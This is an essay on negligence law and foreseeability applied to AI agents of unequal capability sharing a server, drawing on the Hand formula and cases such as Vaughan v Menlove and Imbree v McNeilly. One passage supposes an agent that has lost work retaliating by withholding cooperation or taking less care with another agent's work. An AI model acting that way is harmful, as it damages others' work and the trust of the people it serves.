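# Foreseeability and Reasonable Care Between AI Agents of Unequal Capability

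## Where accident ends and negligence begins

Negligence is unintended harm that reasonable care would have prevented. In an accident, the harm is also unintended, but whoever caused it was not at fault for failing to prevent it. The distinction comes from the law and ethics of dealings between people, where it often determines who pays. It applies as readily to AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose and carry out actions toward a goal, since one agent can destroy another's work without meaning to. But agents can differ greatly in capability, meaning what they are able to do, including how well they can predict the results of their actions. One agent may have been unable to foresee a harm that another could easily have predicted.

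Suppose two agents share a server. One of them restarts it without checking whether anything is running, and the restart destroys a job that the other had not yet saved. Both agree that this is what happened. They can still disagree about whether it was an accident, because that depends on how much care the first agent owed. Under a common standard, every agent doing the same activity owes the same care, whatever its capability. Under an own-capability standard, each owes the care that fits what it was able to foresee and do. A better-placed-agent rule puts the duty, or the loss, on whichever party could have prevented the harm more easily. (Strict liability sidesteps the matter. As Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, defines it, injurers pay for all the accident losses they cause, however careful they were.)

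### What the agent foresaw, could have foreseen and should have foreseen

Disputes about negligence tend to depend on foreseeability, meaning whether the agent, or whoever it is compared with, could have predicted the harm. The term combines several separate questions.

What the agent foresaw is a matter of fact. Either it considered that a restart might destroy someone's work, and put some probability on it, or it did not. What the agent could have foreseen is also a fact, but one about ability. It is the probability the agent would have reached had it considered the matter with the information and skill it had. Inspecting the agent cannot establish what it should have foreseen, because that depends on a standard of care, the amount of precaution against which someone judges the conduct, and the standard must come from outside the agent's own record.

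Philosophers disagree about how much actual foresight blame requires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* distinguishes a "foresight" view, on which people are responsible only for the consequences they foresaw, from a "foreseeability" view, which adds consequences they did not foresee but reasonably could have. In one of its examples, a pilot skips part of her pre-flight checklist without thinking of a crash, though she would have named a crash as the reason not to rush if anyone had asked. Some theorists count that latent belief as foresight, while others require a conscious belief. An AI agent can be in the same position if it restarts a server without including the risk to running jobs in its plan, though it would have listed that risk if asked.

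Under American law, a person can be negligent without having foreseen the risk. *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* (Zipursky, 2009) discusses how foreseeability is treated in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs. Under the Restatement, a person is negligent if they fail to exercise reasonable care, and the risk need only be one that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how likely an injury is.

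That last point matters because the precaution at issue here is a way of finding out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives a close parallel. John presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. It starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John's ignorance of what the button did might excuse him, but most philosophers hold that it is blameworthy and no excuse if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread or ignored a conspicuous sign above the button. Volitionists reply that John is to blame for ignoring the sign only if he was aware at the time that ignoring it was wrong. Applied consistently, their argument could excuse much ordinary carelessness. It would also make a poor rule for two agents on one server, since an agent could avoid blame by never considering risks.

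The agent may have been negligent even if it did not know a job was running. It did not know because it did not look, and it was negligent if, based on what it knew at the time, a running job was likely enough to give it reason to look.

Nor does the agent need to have foreseen this particular job. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, retells for AI researchers a 1949 American case in which a young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline, in a room with a lighted gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. Nobody could have predicted the rat. The court held the company liable anyway, because an explosion was the kind of accident to expect from using gasoline that way. On the server, likewise, the harm to foresee is the loss of somebody's unsaved work. (Some philosophers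 want foresight of the specific consequence before they will assign moral blame, so the legal answer is not the only one on offer.)

### The Hand formula

A court case about a barge gives the best-known answer to how likely harm must be before a precaution becomes obligatory. On January 4, 1944, six barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had readjusted the mooring lines. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in her, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours before the barges broke away. The court had to decide whether her owner was careless to leave her unattended and should therefore bear part of the loss.

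Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, found no general rule in the earlier cases and explained why there could not be one. The owner's duty depends on three things that vary with time and place: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution when

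*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand put no numbers into his formula. He noted that the January days were short and that tugs were constantly moving barges around the busy wartime harbor. He held only that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless there was some excuse for the absence. The attendant was entitled to go ashore at times. The owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

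The product *P* × *L* is the expected loss, the average loss over many repetitions. In Shavell's illustration, a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000 is equivalent, for someone indifferent to risk, to paying $10,000 for certain. Shavell also shows why reasonable care falls short of all possible care. In his example, an accident that costs 100 happens 15% of the time if no care is taken. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, while high care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%. Moderate care is worth taking because it saves 5 in expected losses for 3, but high care is not, because it saves only 2 more for another 3. A precaution's value therefore depends on how much expected loss it removes. This is the economists' development of the idea, and Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that the test Hand himself applied was somewhat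 different.

Zipursky objects more fundamentally that the three variables can help someone decide how to avoid negligence but do not capture its legal meaning, which is falling short of what a reasonably prudent person would do. Weighing *B* against *P* × *L* also suggests that the actor knew of the risk and accepted it, whereas most negligence is inadvertent. This objection seems right for drivers and barge owners, but it matters less in the server case, where the numbers are given and the dispute is over whose to use.

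The lost job was worth 1,000 and a check would have cost 20, in whatever unit the two agents keep accounts. If the check would have revealed the job and prevented the entire loss, the formula requires a check whenever the chance of harm is above 2%, because 20 is 2% of 1,000.

Suppose the weak agent did the restart. Even at its best, it can foresee only a 1% chance that a restart will destroy anything. Its expected loss is 10, half the cost of checking, so skipping the check was reasonable and the loss was an accident. If the strong agent had done the restart instead, it could have foreseen a 10% chance. Its expected loss would have been 100, five times the cost of checking, so skipping the check would have been negligent.

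The two percentages can both be right, because each agent is estimating from the information it can use. Suppose 1,000 restarts all look alike to the weak agent, and 10 of them destroy something. Its estimate of 1% is then accurate. The strong agent notices a pattern in the server's traffic that picks out 50 of the 1,000, and 5 of those 50 destroy something, so its estimate of 10% is accurate too. In hindsight the probability was 100%, since a job was in fact running, but hindsight is no help in judging care. As Zipursky explains, negligence law is concerned with how the risk looked to a reasonable person beforehand.

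Unequal capability could also affect the burden of checking. Zipursky imagines a homeowner complaining that the builder could have made a fireplace safer with a cheap special resin, and observes that it surely matters whether a reasonable architect could have known of the resin when the house was built. Similarly, one short command may list every running job, but the check is not easy for a weak agent that has no way to learn of the command. The example omits this complication, so its agents differ only in the probability they can see.

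### How the verdict changes with the measure

Someone still has to choose the probability that goes into the formula. The agent that lost its job might base that number on the harm-doer's foresight, or on what it would have foreseen itself in the same position. Or both agents might accept a common figure, say 3%, as the risk that anyone restarting a shared server must take into account.

| Foresight used as the measure | The weak agent did the harm | The strong agent did the harm |
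|---|---|---|
| The harm-doer's own | 1%, expected loss 10: accident | 10%, expected loss 100: negligence |
| The judging agent's (here, the other agent) | 10%, expected loss 100: negligence | 1%, expected loss 10: accident |
| A common level | 3%, expected loss 30: negligence | 3%, expected loss 30: negligence |

Using the judge's foresight instead of the harm-doer's reverses both verdicts. When the weak agent did the harm, it can point out that nothing it could see justified spending 20 on a check. The strong agent can reply that it would have checked in the same position, and that the check was obviously worth it. They may have exchanged logs and agree on every fact, including the 1,000, the 20, and that one of them could see a 1% risk and the other 10%. They still disagree about fault because each uses a different number for *P*.

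Judging an agent by its victim's foresight is hard to defend as a principle, because the same restart by the same agent becomes negligent or innocent depending on whose job it destroyed. It is still an easy habit to fall into, because judges ask what they would have done in the agent's place and forget to set aside their own abilities. The habit can also make a judge too lenient. A weak agent that relies on its own 1% estimate of the risk will excuse a strong agent that could have estimated it at 10%.

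Under the common level, both agents get the same verdict, but that verdict depends on where the level is set. At 3%, which is above the 2% threshold, both are negligent, even though the weak agent could not see the risk. At 1.5%, the expected loss would be 15 and neither would be negligent. The verdict also depends on how reliable the check is. If it caught only half of the running jobs, it would save 15 at the common level of 3%, less than its cost, and the loss would count as an accident for both agents. Judged by its own 10%, the strong agent would still be negligent, since even a half-reliable check would have saved 50.

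The table also leaves out what the agent that caused the harm actually foresaw. A strong agent that never considered the jobs that were running did not foresee the harm. This excuses it if negligence requires actual foresight, but it is as negligent as before if the test is what it could have foreseen.

### Who answers for the loss today

Neither agent would be the defendant in court. On July 7, 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version of *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on non-deliberate harm. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* that the starting point is that AI systems have no legal personality, so they cannot themselves be liable, and responsibility falls on the people and companies that develop,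 deploy and use them. Vicarious liability, the doctrine that sometimes makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit even when the employers did nothing wrong themselves, does not apply to AI systems. Tom Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the doctrine makes one person answer for another, and an AI system is not a legal person.

If the companies behind the two agents have agreed by contract who bears the risk of lost work, the contract will usually decide the matter. Otherwise, the claim would have to be made in negligence. The Taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable in negligence for harm from an AI system's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability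 for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Strict liability for defective products is likely to apply only in narrow circumstances, mainly to AI built into physical goods. If no one is at fault, whoever suffered the loss bears it.

Negligence in such a case depends on what the companies could foresee. A weak agent may have had no way of seeing that its restart was dangerous, but the firm that let it restart a shared server could foresee that it would sometimes destroy things. The deployer can then be negligent even though the agent's action was an accident. The law could change. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) raised the possibility of giving AI systems some form of legal personality, but the Commission called the option potentially radical and did not propose it.

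Even so, the agents cannot leave the question to the lawyers. The same paper anticipated that AI agents would begin interacting with one another, and an agent that has just lost a job to another's restart has to choose a response, probably long before any person hears of it. It can excuse the loss and go on sharing the server, lodge a claim for the 1,000 to be settled between the owners, or retaliate by withholding cooperation or taking less care with the other agent's work. Excusing negligence gives the other agent no reason to check next time. But if the agent punishes what the other sincerely regards as an accident, the other will see an unprovoked attack and may retaliate.

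## The view that every agent owes the same care

Suppose one agent restarts a shared server and another loses a job that was running on it. If both accept the same standard of care, they can settle who was at fault without finding out what either could have foreseen. They need to know only what the first agent did and what anyone restarting a shared server ought to do. Courts have mostly judged human carelessness this way since the nineteenth century, even when the person who caused harm may have been doing their best.

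Petersen, in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, summarizes the English case of 1837 that made the rule famous. Menlove kept a haystack near two cottages belonging to Vaughan. Neighbors repeatedly warned him that it was a fire hazard, and he responded by putting a chimney through it. The stack burst into flames, and the fire spread to the cottages and destroyed them. Menlove's lawyers argued that he had acted to the best of his judgment and should not have to pay for the misfortune of lacking more of it. Chief Justice Tindal disagreed. People's judgment varies as much as the length of their feet, he said, and liability that varied with it would follow no rule at all. Menlove owed the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. (The warnings make this an easier case than its reputation suggests. Once his neighbors had told him of the danger, Menlove could hardly claim that it was beyond his foresight, so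 an own-capability standard might have caught him too.)

Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court, defended the rule in *The Common Law* (1881). One of his reasons was that nobody can measure a person's powers and limitations precisely. He thought a better reason was that people who live together must give up some of their peculiarities for the general welfare. A man born hasty and awkward may have a good excuse in heaven, but his accidents trouble his neighbors as much as if he had been careless, so they require him to meet their standard or pay for the harm.

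The same is true on the server, where the lost job was worth 1,000 whichever agent did the restart. Under an own-capability standard, the job's owner would recover the 1,000 if the strong agent destroyed it and nothing if the weak agent did, although the owner had no say in which agent restarted the server.

A uniform standard of care also lets agents plan around what others will do. If every agent checks for running jobs before restarting a server, an agent can leave an hour's work unsaved without worrying about who else is on the server. If each agent checked only when it could see a reason to, the others would have to learn how capable it is or save their work more often than they would like. Under a uniform standard, an agent also gains nothing by appearing less capable than it is, because it would owe the same care.

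Holmes also wanted standards that people could know in advance, and he expected experience to replace the vague duty to be prudent with duties to do particular things. He cited a law of King Alfred's about a man who impales himself on a spear that someone else is carrying. The carrier was liable if the point was three fingers higher than the butt, but not if the spear was level. A rule for shared servers could be just as plain, such as requiring an agent to list the running jobs before restarting, and two agents with the same log would have little to dispute about whether it was followed.

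Holmes allowed exceptions for a distinct incapacity that everyone can recognize. The law does not require a blind man to see, but he must take his blindness into account when deciding what to do. A weak agent might ask for the same allowance if its limits were plain to everyone on the server. Courts have considered a similar request from learner drivers, who often have to display plates showing their inexperience.

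### The learner driver

In *Nettleship v Weston*, an English case of 1971, a man gave driving lessons to a friend's wife after checking her insurance. She drove into a lamp-post and he was hurt. Lord Denning held that she owed the same care as any other driver. PolyU's *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)* quotes the phrase that a common standard "eliminates the personal equation." The instructor's question about the insurance showed that he had not accepted the risk of her lack of skill. According to vLex's *Hinkson v Holder*, a later case that drew on this one, the learner had to pay only half the damages for his broken kneecap.

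Australia's highest court at first took a different view. Case Judgments' *Cook v Cook (1986)* describes a driver who had never held a license or a learner's permit, and whose passenger knew this and encouraged her to drive. The court held that she owed this passenger, who was supervising her, only the care expected of an unqualified and inexperienced driver, though she still owed ordinary care to everyone else. The passenger was supervising because the driver lacked skill, so it seemed unreasonable to let the passenger demand skill from her.

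The High Court of Australia abandoned this rule twenty-two years later, in *Imbree v McNeilly* (2008). Paul Imbree had let sixteen-year-old Jesse McNeilly drive on a gravel road in the Northern Territory, though he knew McNeilly had no permit. McNeilly swerved around a piece of tire. Imbree yelled at him to brake, but McNeilly turned sharply back and accelerated, and the car rolled. The crash left Imbree tetraplegic, and his damages came to more than $9.5 million.

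Four judges in the lower courts had tried to apply the rule from *Cook*, and Chief Justice Gleeson observed that they produced four different results. The trial judge found carelessness beyond inexperience and reduced the damages by 30% for Imbree's share of the fault. On appeal, one judge found McNeilly careless both in swerving off the road and in accelerating, and reduced the damages by half. Another found him careless only in swerving, and reduced them by two-thirds. The last thought that he had met the standard of a driver with his limited skills, and so had not been negligent. All four were trying to separate what McNeilly did because he was inexperienced from what he did because he was careless. Two AI agents applying a standard based on each agent's own capability would have to make the same distinction.

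The High Court majority also had reasons of principle. Under *Cook*, a driver could owe different standards of care to two people who suffered identical injuries in the same crash, if one of them was supervising. Other passengers usually know that the driver is a learner, and people on the road can see the plates, but nobody had proposed lowering the standard of care owed to them. The judges saw no reason why the supervisor's knowledge should lower it either. They also thought "inexperienced" was too vague to serve as a standard, since it covers both a learner on a first lesson and one who is ready to pass the test.

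Contributory negligence already gave the law a better way to deal with a bad supervisor. It reduces a victim's damages when the victim's own carelessness helped cause the harm, without changing the driver's standard of care. The High Court of Australia's summary, *Paul Anthony Imbree v Jessie McNeilly and Qantas Airways Limited* (2008), records that the judges voted six to one against following *Cook* and unanimously restored the 30% reduction in damages.

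Goh (2009), in *Imbree v. McNeilly*, states that the standard of care depends on the type of activity, not on the category of person doing it, a principle that textbooks had used *Nettleship* to illustrate. By this reasoning, an AI agent labeled as weak would owe as much care as an unlabeled one. Other agents that ignored the label and left their work exposed might recover less in damages.

### How high to set the level for AI

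Judges and jurors have a fair idea of how an ordinary driver behaves, because most of them drive, but they have no such idea of how an ordinary AI agent behaves. Most of the serious attempts to define a standard come from work on self-driving cars.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with the aim that self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". *Automated vehicles* (2026), a Department for Transport consultation paper from June, proposed setting the standard at exactly that level. This is higher than the average driver's standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. The Department decided against a still higher standard, partly because nobody had defined one and partly because it expected extra British requirements to delay vehicles that would make the roads safer.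 It would assess how a vehicle behaves, including whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather, and would set no numerical target for accidents.

These principles are not yet final. The consultation ran until September 9, 2026, and the final version will go to Parliament for approval next year, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The technology industry supports the proposed level, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. International rules have moved faster. In June a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which also require a vehicle to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An official involved expects them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News'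 *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

In Britain, the careful and competent driver mainly determines which vehicles may use the roads. It has less to do with who pays after a crash. Anthony Gold Solicitors' *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that, under an earlier law, the insurer compensates the victims of a vehicle that was driving itself, and they need not prove negligence. (The firm doubts that this covers the robotaxis that began carrying passengers in London in September, because a safety driver supervises them.)

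A human standard of care is easy to explain, but it works best for tasks that people and machines do in much the same way. It is hard to say how a careful, competent human would manage a server that a hundred agents are using at once. The standard also does not change as machines improve.

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) proposes a standard of care that would rise as computers become safer. American law generally judges people by negligence but holds the suppliers of machines strictly liable for the same injuries, which Abbott argues discourages firms from replacing a dangerous human with a safer machine. Abbott therefore proposes that a supplier be liable only for negligence if it can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person. Once computers are safer than people and practical to use in their place, courts should judge people by what a computer would have done. People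 could still drive, but doing their best would no longer protect them from liability. Eventually courts would judge computers against other computers. Abbott expects that by then computers will do so little harm that the standard's main effect will be to make people liable for nearly all the harm they cause.

Abbott borrows Holmes's phrase to say that everyone is "hasty and awkward" beside the reasonable computer. The argument follows from Holmes, and human readers who find it unfair may have more sympathy for the weak agent on the server. The standard is harder to apply between two AI agents, because somebody must decide which computers set it. If the best available computer sets it, almost every agent will fall short. Chagal-Feferkorn (2021), in *How Can I Tell if My Algorithm Was Reasonable?*, proposes a "reasonable algorithm" standard that accounts for the differences between human and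 machine decisions, but that does not by itself settle how good the algorithm has to be.

### The pooled accident rate

In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an AI system would be negligent if it caused injury more often than the combined rate for humans and AI systems doing the same kind of thing. Diamantis thinks that comparing AI only with humans would set too low a standard, since AI can and should do better at many tasks, while many fields have too few AI systems to compare with one another.

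Suppose human drivers have 4 accidents per million miles, system X has 2, and system Y has 3. Humans do most of the driving at first, but X later does most of it.

| Driver | Accidents per million miles | Share of driving at first | Share of driving later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4 | 90% | 20% |
| System X | 2 | 8% | 60% |
| System Y | 3 | 2% | 20% |
| **Pooled rate** | | **3.82** | **2.6** |

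The pooled rate is the average of the drivers' accident rates, weighted by each driver's share of the miles. At first it is 0.90 × 4 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 3 = 3.82, so Y, whose rate is 3, meets the standard. Later the shares change and the pooled rate falls to 0.20 × 4 + 0.60 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 = 2.6, which makes Y negligent even though its driving has not changed.

Diamantis counts this as an advantage, because the standard for AI becomes stricter as AI improves. The standard is also hard for Y's maker to meet. Y's rate would have to fall to 2.5, the average for everyone else on the road. Cutting it to 2.6 would not be enough, because that improvement would also lower the pooled rate. If the humans then stopped driving, either X or Y would always be negligent unless their rates were identical, however safe both had become.

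The rule is much more lenient toward X. In the later period, humans and Y average 3.5 accidents, so X could let its rate rise from 2 to 3.5 before it became negligent. It would still pay for none of its accidents, even though it does most of the driving and was once much safer.

In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis said there would be no liability if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided the system caused fewer accidents than the baseline. A system that caused slightly more accidents than the baseline would be liable for all of them, including those that no driver could have avoided. Liability would therefore depend very little on how the system behaved in any particular crash. An agent with an excellent record could restart a server in an obviously careless way, destroy another agent's work and owe nothing,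 which the other agent might find hard to accept.

A pooled rate also has the practical problems that the Department for Transport noted when it rejected numerical targets for self-driving vehicles. Early deployments would be too small to give statistically significant results, safety varies between types of road, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorize a vehicle. If accidents happen independently, Y would need to drive about 18 million miles before the difference between its rate of 3 and the pooled rate of 3.82 was likely to be statistically significant. A system that drove mostly on quiet roads would also look safer than it was.

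AI agents that restart servers thousands of times could collect enough data much sooner than cars can, but it would be harder to decide which of their actions count as the same activity. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that most legal writing on AI liability has dealt with narrow systems such as those in self-driving cars, whereas the models behind today's agents work across many fields. An agent might restart a server during a software project, a scientific analysis or a customer's refund, and its pooled rate would depend on which of these were included.

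A rule like "list the running jobs before restarting" looks more useful between agents than any of these measures, at least for routine actions. It does not require a human equivalent or years of accident data, and a weak agent can follow it without understanding the danger. The pooled rate seems better suited to deciding whether a deployer should use a system at all.

### Weak agents, strong agents and the deployer's choice

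The main objection to a common standard is that it is too harsh on weak agents and too easy on strong ones. If the common level is 3%, the weak agent on the server is negligent even though it used all the foresight it had. The standard therefore seems to treat being unable to do better as doing wrong.

Gleeson answered in *Imbree* that McNeilly "chose to drive", and so took on both the capacity to hurt people and the responsibility that went with it. Someone who takes up a task without the skill it needs may be negligent simply for starting. This does not require the impossible of anyone, since a person who cannot drive safely can usually leave the driving to someone else.

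An AI agent may have had no choice about taking on a task, but its deployer chose to assign it. Similarly, under the Department for Transport's draft principles, a self-driving vehicle should operate only within the limits its makers designed it for, and should be able to respond when it risks exceeding them. A firm that gives a weak agent the power to restart a shared server has decided that the agent is good enough for the job, and it is reasonable to ask the firm to pay if the agent is not.

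How convincing this is depends on what else the deployer could have done. On the server, 10 of every 1,000 restarts are harmful, and together they destroy work worth 10,000. To catch them, the weak agent would have to check all 1,000 restarts, which would cost 20,000, twice what it could save. The strong agent would check only the 50 restarts that look dangerous to it, which would cost 1,000 and save 5 jobs together worth 5,000. The net gain would be 4,000, or an average of 4 for each of the 1,000 restarts.

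If the strong agent would have cost the deployer an extra 3 per restart, using the weak one was careless, and the common standard rightly makes the deployer bear the loss. If the strong agent would have cost an extra 10, using the weak one was sensible, but the common standard would still make the deployer pay for losses that were not worth preventing. It would not lead to more care either, because paying for 10 lost jobs is cheaper than making 1,000 checks. The common standard therefore works much like strict liability for a weak agent in this position.

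That may be acceptable for deciding who pays. Gleeson said that negligence law would be intolerably harsh on uninsured drivers, since a moment's inattention can do more damage than most of them could afford. He also noted that people can be liable for enormous losses when their moral fault is slight. A deployer can buy insurance or include the expected losses in its prices. Retaliation against the weak agent is much harder to justify, because the agent did not choose the task and could not have seen the danger. A claim against the deployer might at least lead it to assign a better agent to the job.

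The deployer's choice doesn't resolve the other half of the objection, which concerns strong agents. Suppose the common level is 1.5%, so that nobody has to check. The strong agent can skip its 50 checks and save 1,000, while the others lose jobs worth 5,000 that it could have saved, and they have no claim against it. Self-driving cars may already be able to take less care than they are capable of and still meet a common standard. The Department for Transport cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars could have six times as many of these crashes and still be safer than the average human driver, although the standard of a careful and competent driver would allow them fewer.

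Raising the common level would make strong agents take more care, but it would also make more weak agents negligent for failing to guard against risks they could not see. Holmes seems to have thought that some people owe more than the ordinary person's foresight, since he wrote that an intelligent and prudent man is answerable when he fails to use the foresight he is capable of. The High Court likewise accepted in *Imbree* that people who profess a special skill must meet a higher standard.

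## The view that each agent is judged by what it could foresee

Blaming someone usually implies that they could have done better. On the shared server, the weak agent could foresee only a 1% risk, too little to justify a check. If the agent that lost the job blames it anyway, the weak agent can fairly ask what it should have done differently with the information it had. Under an own-capability standard, this reply is a valid defense, because the only fair comparison is between what an agent did and the best it could have done.

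The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the argument its best-known form in "Negligence, Mens Rea and Criminal Responsibility" (1961). He was answering lawyers who thought it wrong to punish anyone for harm they had not foreseen. Hart thought people are often to blame for failing to think, since taking precautions may include finding out about dangers before acting. But he thought a court should ask two questions before it punishes. Did the accused fail to take precautions that any reasonable person with normal capacities would have taken? And could the accused, with their own mental and physical capacities, have taken them? A common standard covers only the first question, and Hart thought a court that never asked the second would sometimes punish people who could not have helped what they did.

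Under this test, a strong agent that never considered the running jobs has no excuse. Whether the weak agent has one depends on what "could" means. It was able to run the check but had no way to see that the check was worth 20. If "could" means only that an agent had the power to act, hardly any agent will have an excuse under the second question, since almost any agent could have taken almost any precaution. Hart's mention of mental capacities suggests that "could" should also cover the ability to recognize the danger. On that reading, the weak agent has an excuse unless it could have followed a known rule to list the running jobs first and did not.

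An AI agent's performance also varies from run to run. An agent that usually notices running jobs may miss them once in fifty restarts, and it is unclear whether it "could" have noticed them that time. In *What Does It Say About Me*, Greenberg compares Hart with the philosopher Joseph Raz, whose theory offers an answer. According to Raz, people are responsible for what results when their rational powers work or misfire within their "domain of secure competence", roughly the things they can normally count on themselves to do. By that test, the agent is responsible for its rare miss, but it would not be responsible if it noticed running jobs only once in fifty restarts.

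Hart was writing about criminal punishment, and his argument applies better to retaliation than to compensation. Someone who has to pay for a loss they could not have avoided is unlucky, but making them pay doesn't require condemning them.

### The "reasonable you"

Ben-Shahar and Porat (2016), in *Personalizing Negligence Law*, propose building the idea into the law of accidents. Instead of comparing a defendant with a reasonable person, a court would apply a "reasonable you" standard, using whatever reliable information it had about that defendant. In one of their examples, a 65-year-old driving at 35 miles per hour hits a child who has run into the street after a ball. Today a court would ask whether that speed was safe for an average driver. Under the proposal, it would first consider that drivers of that age may react more slowly, and would then look at this driver's own record, reflexes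 and habits. It might conclude that 35 was too fast for him, even though it would have been fine for most people. (Tailoring the standard does not always favor the weak. Ben-Shahar and Porat would ask more of people whose limits make them dangerous, and less of people who find care unusually costly.)

Holmes thought nobody could measure a person's powers precisely. Ben-Shahar and Porat answer that insurers already predict risk from large amounts of personal data, and that courts could do the same. They also expect drivers to find a personal standard easier to predict than the present one, because people know more about their own abilities than about the average person's. They concede that beginners may not know how good they are, and that other people overrate themselves. To keep the task manageable, courts could choose among a few levels of care. In the same conditions, one driver's limit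 might be 15 miles per hour, another's 20 and a third's 25. That would leave less room for disagreement than the Australian judges had when they tried to allow for a learner's inexperience, though someone would still have to decide which level suited each driver.

On the server, this approach would lead both agents to take only worthwhile precautions. The weak agent would make no checks, and the strong one would check only the restarts that looked dangerous to it.

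### Protection that depends on who does the harm

An agent that loses a job may object if its compensation depends on who did the damage. The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib, whose view Ben-Shahar and Porat discuss, argues that an injurer should not be able to set the boundary between his own rights and the victim's. If a weak agent owes less care because care is harder for it, its weakness determines how safe everyone else's work is.

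Ben-Shahar and Porat reply that nobody can judge whether a risk is unreasonable without considering the burden of reducing it. If a new technology made some precaution ten times cheaper, victims could reasonably expect more of it. They add that the objection gives no reason to excuse highly skilled people from doing more than average. They also argue that victims are treated equally if everyone is equally likely to meet every kind of injurer, because everyone then gets the same mixture of better and worse protection and bears only the losses that injurers were not suited to prevent. This argument fits drivers better than agents on servers, because an agent may spend months beside the same weak agent and bear the losses from all of that agent's accidents.

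Ben-Shahar and Porat admit they cannot show that victims would bear fewer uncompensated losses overall. On the server, whether they would depends on which common standard the personal one replaces. Suppose each agent makes 1,000 restarts, 10 of which will destroy a job worth 1,000 unless the agent checks first, and the strong agent checks the 50 that look dangerous whenever it would otherwise have to pay for the damage. The table gives the victims' uncompensated losses.

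| Standard of care | Weak agent's restarts | Strong agent's restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Own-capability | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Common level of 1.5% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Common level of 3% | 0 | 0 |

Victims do better under the own-capability standard than at a common level of 1.5%, which requires no checks. At a common level of 3%, each agent is negligent whenever it skips a check, so victims recover all the losses the agents fail to prevent. Victims would be 15,000 worse off under the own-capability standard than at 3%.

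As a compromise, the law could avoid this loss by raising the standard for people who are unusually skilled or unusually dangerous and keeping the average standard for everyone else. Ben-Shahar and Porat observe that victims would then gain safety without giving anything up. American law already does this to some extent for people with unusual skill.

### The one-way rule in American law

Under section 12 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a court deciding whether someone took reasonable care considers any skills or knowledge they have beyond those of most people. There is no matching allowance for people with less skill or knowledge, an arrangement Ben-Shahar and Porat call a "one-way street". Under section 11, courts disregard an adult's mental or emotional disability, and a comment on section 12 extends this to below-average judgment, knowledge and skill in general.

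The rule that everyone is held to the same standard of care has exceptions. Courts compare a physically disabled person with a careful person who has the same disability, so a deaf person need not listen for a train before crossing the tracks. They compare a child with a careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, but often drop this allowance when the child does something adults do, such as driving a car. A similar allowance might be made for a weak AI agent, though perhaps not when it restarts a server that others depend on, which looks more like driving.

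Most American courts also make allowances for a victim's mental disability when deciding whether the victim took enough care to protect themselves. A similar rule for AI agents would let a weak agent that had left its work unsaved recover more compensation than a strong agent that had done the same.

Courts do not consistently hold people with special skill to a higher standard. According to Ben-Shahar and Porat, a Massachusetts court expected more of a hockey coach because of his experience, while a Maryland court approved an instruction not to expect more of a professional racing driver. Where courts ignore special skill, insurers are unlikely to make up for the omission. They set premiums by what a policyholder is likely to owe, and under an average standard a highly skilled driver who takes average care owes nothing.

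In the server case, under a one-way rule with a common level of 1.5%, the strong agent would be negligent because it is judged by its own 10%, and the weak agent would be excused. If the common level were 3%, both would be negligent. The rule therefore requires strong agents to use their foresight, but it protects a weak agent only if the common level is low enough.

The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, has a similar rule. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, such a person must show the care and competence normal for the work, taking into account any special skill or knowledge they have. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses this rule as a guide for AI without claiming that it applies directly. The rule suggests that an AI agent built for a particular field should meet a higher standard there than a general-purpose agent doing the same work.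 Kolt finds this reasonable at first glance but worries that the best-resourced developers, such as OpenAI and Google, might escape the higher standard by not building specialized agents. That would leave the work to companies with fewer resources, whose agents might be less reliable and less safe.

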